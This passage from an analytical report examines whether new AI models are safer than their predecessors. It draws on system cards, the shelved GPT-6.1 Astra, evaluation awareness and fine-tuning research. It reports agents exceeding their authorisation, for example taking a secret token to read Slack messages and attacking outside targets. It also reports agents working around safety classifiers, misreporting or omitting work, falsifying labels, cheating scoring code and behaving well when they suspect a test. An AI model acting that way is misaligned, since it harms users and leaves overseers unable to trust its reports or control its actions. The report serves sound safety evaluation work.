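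On alignment tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview, and ahead of every other previous Claude model. Mythos 5 also had the best score so far on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5, released at the end of the same month, posed a "very low" alignment risk, but a higher one than previous Sonnet models.

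On Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1, released in September, showed less misaligned behaviour than Mythos 5, which it replaced, but slightly more than Opus 5, a model from another product line. It was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe users' unproven claims of authority. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

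Not every Claude release brought a notable decline. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 generally did as well as or better than Opus 4.7 on harmful requests, mental health, child safety and bias. This fits the claim of steady improvement, though "generally" allows for exceptions.

### What the list of cases can support

The table lists the main cases. Decimal scores are the share of acceptable answers, so lower is worse, while percentages are the rate of bad behaviour, so higher is worse.

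| New model | Compared with | Worse on | Change | Developer's explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | Harassment; hate | 0.815 to 0.747; 0.883 to 0.839 | None | Promised improvements |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.1 Instant | Hate; jailbreaks | 0.897 to 0.802; 0.976 to 0.878 | Grader errors for some jailbreaks | Promised to investigate jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Answers about missing images, loose format | 34.1% to 54% | Stricter instruction following, in part | Disclosed |
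| GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | Sexual content; self-harm | 0.926 to 0.866; 0.923 to 0.895 | None | Filters; monitoring |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Prompt injection | 0.998 to 0.963 (1.000 in July) | None | None stated |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Gore; sexual content | 0.867 to 0.703; 0.857 to 0.806 | None | Filters; protections for minors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Severe overreach in coding | Higher, still rare | Greater persistence | Advice to supervise; research |
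| Grok 4.1 | Grok 4 | Lying; sycophancy | 43% to 49%; 7% to 19% | None | None stated |
| Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.1 | Malicious agent tasks; prompt injection | 14% to 30%; 5% to 33% | None | More mitigations under study |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5 | StrongReject; lying | 1.5% to 3.9%; 0.67% to 1.90% | None | None stated |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Earlier Claude models | Suicide and self-harm | Described in words | None in the summary | New system prompt |
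| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Overall misaligned behaviour | "Slight" | None in the summary | None in the summary |

The developer released the model in all 12 cases. In this period, OpenAI decided to shelve one other model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026.

The table refutes the strict claim that each new model is at least as safe as its predecessor on every measure. It doesn't show that models became less safe overall, because it leaves out the gains, several of which were larger than the losses. GPT-5.2 Thinking, for example, cut deception in live traffic by almost four fifths. The table also can't show which company's models regress most often, since the number of rows depends on how much each company publishes.

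OpenAI accounts for seven of the 12 rows largely because it publishes scores for old and new models side by side in many categories. Each extra category is another chance of a false alarm, so open reporting can make a careful developer look worse than a secretive one. Anthropic's cards are so long that few users will read far enough to learn how large a "slight" regression was. Mowshowitz calls them "giant doorstops", though he values them more than OpenAI's shorter ones.

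Missing and late model cards hide regressions. Google published the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people began using the model in spring 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, but its card is dated 20 August. Grok 4.20 was already available in xAI's apps when the company published its card. Until a card appears, users can't know what has got worse, and journalists and researchers have nothing to check the launch claims against. Some updates, such as the April 2025 GPT-4o update, never get a card, so a count based on cards will miss any regressions in them.

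Mowshowitz proposes that every developer run all the safety tests that any developer runs. Developers would then gain much less from choosing their own measures, and readers could compare companies as well as versions. A reader of his post pointed out that the more organisations handle a test, the more likely its questions are to leak into the training data of the next models, which would then score well whether or not they had become safer.

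## GPT-6 Astra and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and dropped the planned launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on almost all of OpenAI's safety tests, so it is a good case for asking whether better scores mean a safer model. OpenAI found before the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two kinds of conduct that matter in an AI agent.

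### GPT-6 Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released Sol in July knowing that it overstepped users' instructions in coding work more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for higher-severity misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that the company's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent.

As in its earlier tests of coding agents, OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue real sessions while a monitor graded any misbehaviour. Over 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at severity 4. In one of Astra's severe cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

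Chance can't plausibly explain the gap. If the two models were equally prone to severe misbehaviour, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur in about 2 of 10,000 comparisons. The size of the reduction is less certain because the counts are small, and it could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

OpenAI also reported gains on tests built to provoke misbehaviour. The figures below are failure rates, so lower is better.

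| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 1 or 2 in the coding simulation | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Harmful side effects in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Trying to get past an automatic reviewer that had refused a command | 5% | 0% |
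| Attacking a planted, off-limits target in a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

The third row is the most relevant to users, because OpenAI's products include the approval rules by default. Astra's failure rate in that row was a little over a third of Sol's, and without the rules it was less than a fifth of Sol's. Astra behaved well with or without the rules, while Sol depended on them, so the gain is largest for companies that build on the model and write their own instructions.

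Astra also reported its work more honestly than Sol. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit misreporting, Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. When a task required a search but the search tool was missing, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often.

Resistance to jailbreaks improved on both of OpenAI's tests. The fairer test uses attackers that adapt to each model. The other favours the newer model because it uses fixed prompts from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to break earlier GPT models.

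In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, 3.77% of attacks succeeded against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. Gray Swan ran its own benchmark of 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier in 2026, before either model was on sale. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI doesn't say whether Sol had the same protection, so the safeguards may account for some of that improvement.

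Astra did worse than Sol on some measures. The monitor flagged it more often for searching for login credentials. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor, which matters for the flag counts because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning.

Astra is therefore better than Sol under most plausible weightings of the different dimensions, but not on every dimension. It is also more capable, so each of its remaining severe failures could do more damage than Sol's. Astra is the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI added monitoring to try to limit that damage, and said before the launch that it would restrict access to the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

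### The corrections of 9 September and the critics

Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the alignment chapter of the system card. The amendments concern what the scores can show.

OpenAI built some of its tests after it finished training Astra, including the ones with the automatic reviewer and the ones with warnings. Astra can't have trained on them, so a good score is some evidence that it learned a general habit.

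According to the amended card, OpenAI built the hacking exercise's planted target, or honeypot, after an incident earlier in 2026 in which its agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, the agents were working on hard problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI says it did not create training exercises to match the test, although its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

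OpenAI added that a test without failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. It told readers to weigh such results alongside the remaining failures, the signs that Astra recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring. It also noted that the honeypot test provides little evidence about other tasks because it involves two planted services in unusually hard exercises.

The last change on that date concerned reasoning about grading. OpenAI now uses "metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The narrower term "oversight gaming" covers cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI removed a chart comparing models on an earlier version of this measure because it caused confusion.

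Critics mostly accepted that Astra was safer than Sol for everyday work, but they disputed that its better scores showed it was better aligned.

OpenAI's launch claim that Astra was the world's most aligned model went further than its tests, because the alignment tests in the system card compare Astra with OpenAI's earlier models. A higher score than Sol's doesn't show whether Astra is better aligned than Anthropic's or Google's models. The system card's wording, "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", is the defensible claim.

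Critics also pointed out that the gains were largest on tests related to the Hugging Face incident. Astra's failure rate fell to zero in the honeypot exercise, which resembles the incident, and on the message board, which tests a behaviour OpenAI had noticed in it. In simulated office work and ordinary coding sessions, failures fell by between half and four fifths. This pattern is consistent with OpenAI having fixed the failures it knew about and left the underlying tendency partly in place, but also with a general improvement, since a test that concentrates on the old model's worst behaviour has the most room for improvement.

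Their strongest argument was that the zero in the honeypot exercise might be a bad sign. A capable model could recognise a planted target, and a model that behaves perfectly only when it would certainly be caught is more dangerous than one that misbehaves openly. Defenders of OpenAI replied that if both 55% and 0% are bad, no result could ever count in a model's favour. Some critics answered that they would have welcomed a fall of a half to three quarters, in line with the other tests.

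Both sides overstate the evidence that the zero score provides. Suppose a model that respects boundaries would score zero nine times in ten, and a model that only recognises honeypots would do so eight times in ten. A zero would then multiply the odds in favour of the respectful model by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which is very little evidence for either side.

Outside tests gave critics stronger evidence. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra never attacked an off-limits target in OpenAI's honeypot exercise, which also tests whether a model will do so when its assigned problem is too hard. This difference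 supports OpenAI's warning that a zero on one test doesn't carry over to the next. The institute's results cover only Astra, so they don't show whether it was better or worse than Sol.

In Apollo Research's simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra also voiced the suspicion that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo had three days for its tests and judged that, with awareness of testing this common, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

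OpenAI's main answer was to recount the severe flags in the coding simulation after removing every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. In the recount, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, a slightly larger gap than before.

To check whether the simulation looked real, OpenAI also showed Sol pairs of transcripts, one original and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was the original. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This is reassuring about the quality of the simulation, but Astra may notice things that Sol misses.

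### How evaluation awareness weakens a comparison

A test score mixes two things: how a model behaves when it takes a situation to be real, and how often it suspects a test. If it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects one, then

observed failure rate = (1 − a) · u

where *a* is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test and *u* is its failure rate when it doesn't. Users care about *u*, because most of their requests are not tests. A successor can improve its score by lowering *u* or by raising *a*.

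In this invented example, the old model fails 18% of the time and its successor fails 9%.

| | Suspects a test | Fails when it doesn't | Test score | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Successor, if it is safer | 10% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Successor, if it spots tests better | 55% | 20% | 9% | 20% |

The last two rows have the same test score, but the successor halves the harm to users in one and leaves it unchanged in the other. Comparing the models' test scores would be sound if both models recognised tests equally often, but newer models tend to recognise them more often.

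OpenAI tried to measure *u* directly by recounting only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. This works if the model writes its suspicions down. Suppose the successor, which spots tests better, is suspicious in 55 of every 100 runs but writes this down in only 20 of them. The recount would keep the other 80 runs, including 9 failures, which gives an apparent failure rate of 11%. The old model would come out at 20% if it always wrote its suspicions down. The successor would seem much safer even after the correction, though its conduct in real use had not changed.

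If Astra were as prone to severe misbehaviour as Sol, it should have received about 73 flags, but it received 34. Suspicion that it was being tested could explain the whole improvement only if it had restrained Astra in the other 39 cases. That is 53% of the expected flags, more than five times the 9.6% of tasks in which Astra voiced any suspicion. This seems a lot for sessions drawn from ordinary work, but it can't be ruled out, because Astra would need to have been suspicious only in the few dozen risky tasks, and those may be the ones that look most like tests. The reduction in the coding simulation is probably mostly real, but the zero in the honeypot exercise deserves much less weight.

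The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility does not mean that the model believed it or acted on it.

At 96%, a recount like OpenAI's becomes nearly useless, because only 20 of 500 test runs would remain. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with a predecessor on the remaining runs would require a very large test, and those runs would be an odd sample, since something about them kept the model from wondering.

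Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute did not accept this as a full defence, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. It was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

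A developer also can't solve this by training a model not to mention tests, since the model could still suspect a test without writing that down. More realistic tests are a better remedy, and the coding simulation is a step in that direction. OpenAI found that the models reasoned about grading and monitoring almost as often in real use as in the simulation. If that holds for later models, a model that behaves well because it thinks someone may be watching would often behave well in real use too, but that is a weak reason to trust it with work that nobody checks.

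### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, build it into ChatGPT and Codex, and offer it for more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had abandoned the launch. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026).

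Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in some respects, including "laziness", the tendency to do less work than a task needs. She said OpenAI withheld it because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, and on how it told users about the work it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both.

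An agent that stays within scope does what the user has authorised and asks before going further. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was willing to go beyond the original request without checking back for directions. Accurate reporting matters because users seldom watch each step and rely on the agent's summary. Exceeding scope and reporting inaccurately make each other worse, because a user can undo an unauthorised change that the agent reports but not one that it leaves out.

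Jain spoke of how the model "communicates back to the user", while the Wall Street Journal reported higher levels of deception than in the predecessor, including cases where the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Both may be describing the same results, Jain more mildly. An agent can misreport its work because it loses track of what it did or because it has learned that a clean summary earns a better score, and the remedy depends on the cause. OpenAI published no scores that would settle this.

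GPT-6.1 Astra's improvement on laziness may be connected to its regression on scope, though this is an inference from the two results and OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI had suspected that greater persistence was behind Sol's overreach, and a model that gives up less easily will more often reach a point where it can continue only by doing something nobody approved. If the two are connected, GPT-6.1 Astra resembles Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed instructions better but violated policy more often. Google accepted that trade, while OpenAI refused a similar one.

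OpenAI itself decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters mentions no government order or demand from an outside tester, and it doesn't name who made the final decision. Outside pressure was still considerable. Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, and OpenAI was under scrutiny because one of its experimental models had accessed Australia's health system database. But good publicity alone probably doesn't explain the decision, because OpenAI gave up a new flagship model just before its annual developer conference in San Francisco, where it has often announced products.

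Without scores, it is hard to say how bad GPT-6.1 Astra was. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra, which had cut Sol's severe misbehaviour by about half, but it might have been better than Sol, which OpenAI had put on sale in July with a known problem of the same kind. If so, OpenAI raised its standard in two months. If GPT-6.1 Astra was also worse than Sol, the company may have applied the same standard. Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, which would fit a higher standard better.

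OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so it published no model card for it. Model cards cover only released models, so a list of regressions drawn from them will miss any that stopped a release. Withholding a model that has become less safe also makes the claim that each release is safer more likely to be true, because the claim doesn't cover every model a company trains.

OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 Astra very differently from the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Before the GPT-4o update, it had no test for sycophancy, and good ratings from users outweighed a few testers' vague sense that something was off. The update reached users and stayed in use for several days. Before GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had tests for both of the behaviours that went wrong and treated a poor result as a reason to stop, as it had promised in 2025 to do for behaviour problems. The model never left the company. Part of the difference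 was luck in which faults appeared. By September 2026 overreach and misreporting were the best-known faults of OpenAI's agents, with several tests each, but a new kind of fault might have gone unmeasured, as sycophancy did. Holding the model back was also easier because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers already had a strong model.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, the area in which GPT-6.1 Astra had overstepped.

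In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. For example, an agent asked to add up sales from three spreadsheets, one of which is missing, might give the total for two without mentioning the third. Nothing in its answer would prompt the user to check the incorrect total.

OpenAI added instructions in Codex, which it says substantially reduce these omissions. This fix is quick and doesn't risk new side effects from retraining. But like Anthropic's new system prompt for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it protects only people who use the company's own product.

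The omissions and the problem that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra's release both concern whether a model reports its work truthfully. OpenAI withheld one model that had regressed in this area and released another that had also regressed. There are reasonable explanations for treating them differently. Leaving out an obstacle is usually less serious than misstating an action, the released model's regression may have been smaller, and OpenAI had a fix that worked in its main coding product. But OpenAI has published no threshold, so nobody outside the company can check that it judged the two models by the same standard.

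The models scored "about the same", but similar scores can hide a decline if the newer model is more aware of being tested. According to the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated. In the formula above, a model that suspects a test 10% of the time and fails 10% of the time otherwise will score 9%. If its successor also scores 9% but suspects a test 30% of the time, it fails nearly 13% of the time when it suspects nothing. There is no sign that GPT-6.2 Astra's awareness rose by anywhere near that much, but the similar scores are still weaker evidence of equal safety than they appear.

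GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore another mixed release. It behaved better in workplace tasks, scored about the same on most other alignment tests, and was worse at disclosing obstacles. It still guessed on more than half of the hard factual questions it couldn't answer correctly.

### What the release rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask whether a new model is safe enough to release. A model can be judged safe enough despite doing worse than its predecessor on a safety test, so neither company automatically withholds a model for that reason.

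OpenAI's firmest rules depend on capability. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI had to apply safeguards even to its own staff's use of Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities and ability to act on its own. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added alignment tests that can block internal use, and a period of restricted use before Astra models become widely available inside the company as coding agents. It also reruns jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to catch old weaknesses that return.

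Jain described "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for public release, higher than the one for internal use. OpenAI has still not published a threshold for public release, but it has promised not to accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain point unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said where that point lies. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

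Anthropic follows the same logic, since it released both Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 with higher risk estimates than before. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Neither step depends on how a model compares with its predecessor.

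A fixed standard can rule out a model that is safer than its predecessor but still not safe enough. If a company accepts severe misbehaviour in up to 1% of tasks, a model at 2% would fail even if the previous one had been at 3%, whereas a rule requiring only improvement would allow it. But a model at 0.8% would pass even if its predecessor had been at 0.2%, and users who switched would face four times the risk. A company could apply both tests and require an explanation whenever a model passes only one. The EU's code of practice includes a comparison between models in its "similarly safe or safer" test. A developer whose model fails that test has to assess it more fully but doesn't have to withhold it.

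## Why safety does not carry over from one version to the next

The argument that each release is safer depends on its fourth premise, that a gain in one version persists into the next. Several cases count against this premise. o3 lost o1's caution about facts, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost the improvement in non-English safety that Google had reported six weeks earlier. In ordinary software, code that nobody edits usually keeps working. A language model has no separate part that holds its safe behaviour. Refusals, honesty and restraint all depend on the same weights (the numbers a model learns), and every round of training changes them, so a gain persists only if the developer protects it or produces it again.

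### A new base model starts without safety training

A new base model learns from text that covers weapons, fraud and abuse along with everything else, and nothing in that training teaches it to refuse. The developer can reuse its old safety examples, graders and written policies, but the new model still has to learn from them, and it may not learn the same things as its predecessor.

Show-o2, an open model that handles both text and images, produces better content than its predecessor, Show-o. But in tests for *UniSAFE* (2026), text attacks succeeded against Show-o2 54.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for Show-o. *UniSAFE* suggests that the underlying language model may be part of the cause. Show-o is built on Phi-1.5 and Show-o2 on Qwen-2.5, which carried the highest risk of the models tested. This is only a hypothesis, because the two versions also differ in other ways.

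Google's open Gemma models became more vulnerable to automated attacks in one generation and less vulnerable in the next. According to *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), these attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma 3 and 12.3% of the time against Gemma 4. Gemma 3's rate was higher than Gemma 2's in every repetition of the experiment. Gemma 3 did worse mainly on cybercrime and misinformation, while the success rate for harassment stayed near zero in every generation. That would fit a developer who had kept up the training for some categories and not for others. But the researchers repeated the experiment only three times per model, too few for any difference between two generations to reach statistical significance.

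### Harmless training can undo refusals

Safety can decline even when a new version keeps the same base model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further trained two finished models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open Llama-2-7b-Chat, on ordinary, harmless data. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday requests and answers, the share of answers with the worst possible rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Malware and fraud were among the categories that worsened most.

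In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) got larger effects from training on only 100 Alpaca examples. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with. The last two columns are for LoRA, which confines the new training to a small add-on set of weights.

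| Model | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | After 100, LoRA | After 5,000, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
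| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The versions with 256 extra safety examples started with a perfect safety score, but after full training on 100 harmless examples they did worse than the models as released. A good safety score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model's safety will survive an update.

The training settings were harsh, which probably inflates the numbers. Guo and colleagues went through the 100 examples five times in small batches, with a learning rate two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues had used for Llama-2. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally do more damage. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. But Qwen lost less than five points and still complied with 63.6% of the harmful requests, so the loss of refusals wasn't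 simply a side effect of a general decline in ability.

One explanation for this fragility is that safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge of harmful subjects intact and mainly changes how the model uses it at the last step. Guo and colleagues tested this by copying the final layer's activity from the safe Llama into the damaged one at the point where the answer begins. This restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusing had beaten complying. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that take spoken input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings, selected with a similarity filter, raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87%, although the models could still detect the harmful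 requests.

Other researchers have proposed different explanations for the weakness, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several. One is that safety training affects only the first few words of an answer. Another is that a model reverts towards what it learned from the much larger body of text it was first trained on. A third is that only a small region of weight settings is safe, and further training moves the model out of it. These explanations are compatible with one another and with Guo's.

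If the knowledge survives, a few safety examples should be enough to repair the model, and in these experiments they were. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after the 100-example training, and 50 did so after the 5,000-example training. General ability mostly held up, though one version of Llama lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no questions. Qi and colleagues had less success when they mixed safety examples into the harmless data. With 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst-rated answers about 20% of the time, against 5.5% before any further training. Guo and colleagues added the safety examples afterwards, which may explain part of the difference, but the models and settings also differed.

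LoRA protected most versions well with 100 training examples but much less well with 5,000. A developer can't rely on it for a major update, which involves far more training than 5,000 examples.

These results probably overstate what happens in a commercial release. A large developer can include safety examples in every round, while the experiments deliberately left them out. Guo and colleagues also studied only small models and didn't test the kind of reinforcement learning that large developers use. The declines in system cards are mostly a few points, not 60 or 70. Still, the experiments show that an update with no harmful content can weaken refusals, and that a developer who doesn't check may not notice.

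### Training that satisfies the grader

The GPT-4o update learned partly from users' thumbs-up ratings. Tests that don't penalise errors favour models that guess, as o3 did. Reasoning models also train on many tasks that software can mark, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. If the marking has a loophole, exploiting it earns the same reward as doing the work, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

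*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after this kind of training, including DeepSeek V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it. The models attempted eight tasks in which an unintended action would score well. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but the file for one article was empty, and the marking software checked only that every answer existed and had the right format. A model gamed the task if it made up a summary without saying the article was missing.

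Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% over the earlier model. It rose least for OLMo, whose "before" version had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose by 43% on non-coding tasks and by 301%, to about four times the earlier level, on coding tasks, which most resemble the training. Some of the increase reflects greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

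*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's main suite of software tasks. On a smaller set of AI research tasks the rate was more than 43 times as high, which implies about 30%, and on one of them o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR thinks one reason may be that o3 could read the whole scoring program on these tasks. When asked to write fast code, o3 instead wrote code that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already worked out, and switched off a feature that the scorer needed to time the code properly.

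These rates come from an earlier version of o3, though METR saw similar results with the released one. METR didn't measure cheating across models, but its impression was that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models. Cheating is therefore a likely regression in o3, though the evidence is weaker than it is for hallucination.

o3 often gave the right answer when asked whether cheating was acceptable. After it had produced the plan described above, METR asked ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 said no every time. Instructions didn't help much either. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, according to the table that Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces from METR. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking for only the methods the task's designer intended gave 95%.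 With 20 runs per prompt, the rise to 95% is three extra runs and could be chance.

Li and colleagues found the same gap between judgement and behaviour in later models. They asked each model to judge its own rule-breaking runs, and seven of the eleven models that had broken rules recognised at least 82% of theirs as unethical. Safety training that teaches a model to state the right rule may therefore not change how it behaves under pressure.

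Experimental evidence also suggests that learning to cheat leads to worse behaviour. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant attacked in 38% of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models in the comparison, including Opus 4.8, attacked.

A habit learned from one reward can also pass into later versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The main source was a reward signal meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The signal tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, however, goblin mentions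 increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then found many of them in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company identified the cause.

Employees and users noticed the goblins because they were funny, not because a test failed. A less visible habit, such as a slight tendency to overstate how much work is finished, could spread the same way and go unnoticed for longer. So unwanted habits can carry over from one version to the next even when safety gains do not.

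Developers have ways to reduce cheating. They can fix the loopholes in the software that grades the model's work. METR prefers this to punishing the model each time a monitor catches it cheating, because punishment also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. Developers can also use inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts openly ask the model to cheat. In an example on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a model trained this way on examples of gaming software tests did not learn to game them. The model probably learns to follow an odd instruction instead of learning to cheat unasked, but Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that researchers poorly understand why it works.

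### Small changes that add up

Developers usually test improvements separately and then combine them, and the combination can behave differently from any of its parts. Suppose a company holds a release if unsafe answers rise by more than 3 percentage points. Its current model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the test prompts, and three teams each propose a change.

| Version | Unsafe answers | Rise | Over the limit? |
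|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 5.0% | | |
| With a friendlier tone | 6.4% | 1.4 | No |
| With fewer refusals | 6.5% | 1.5 | No |
| With more persistence | 6.4% | 1.4 | No |
| With all three | 9.3% | 4.3 | Yes |

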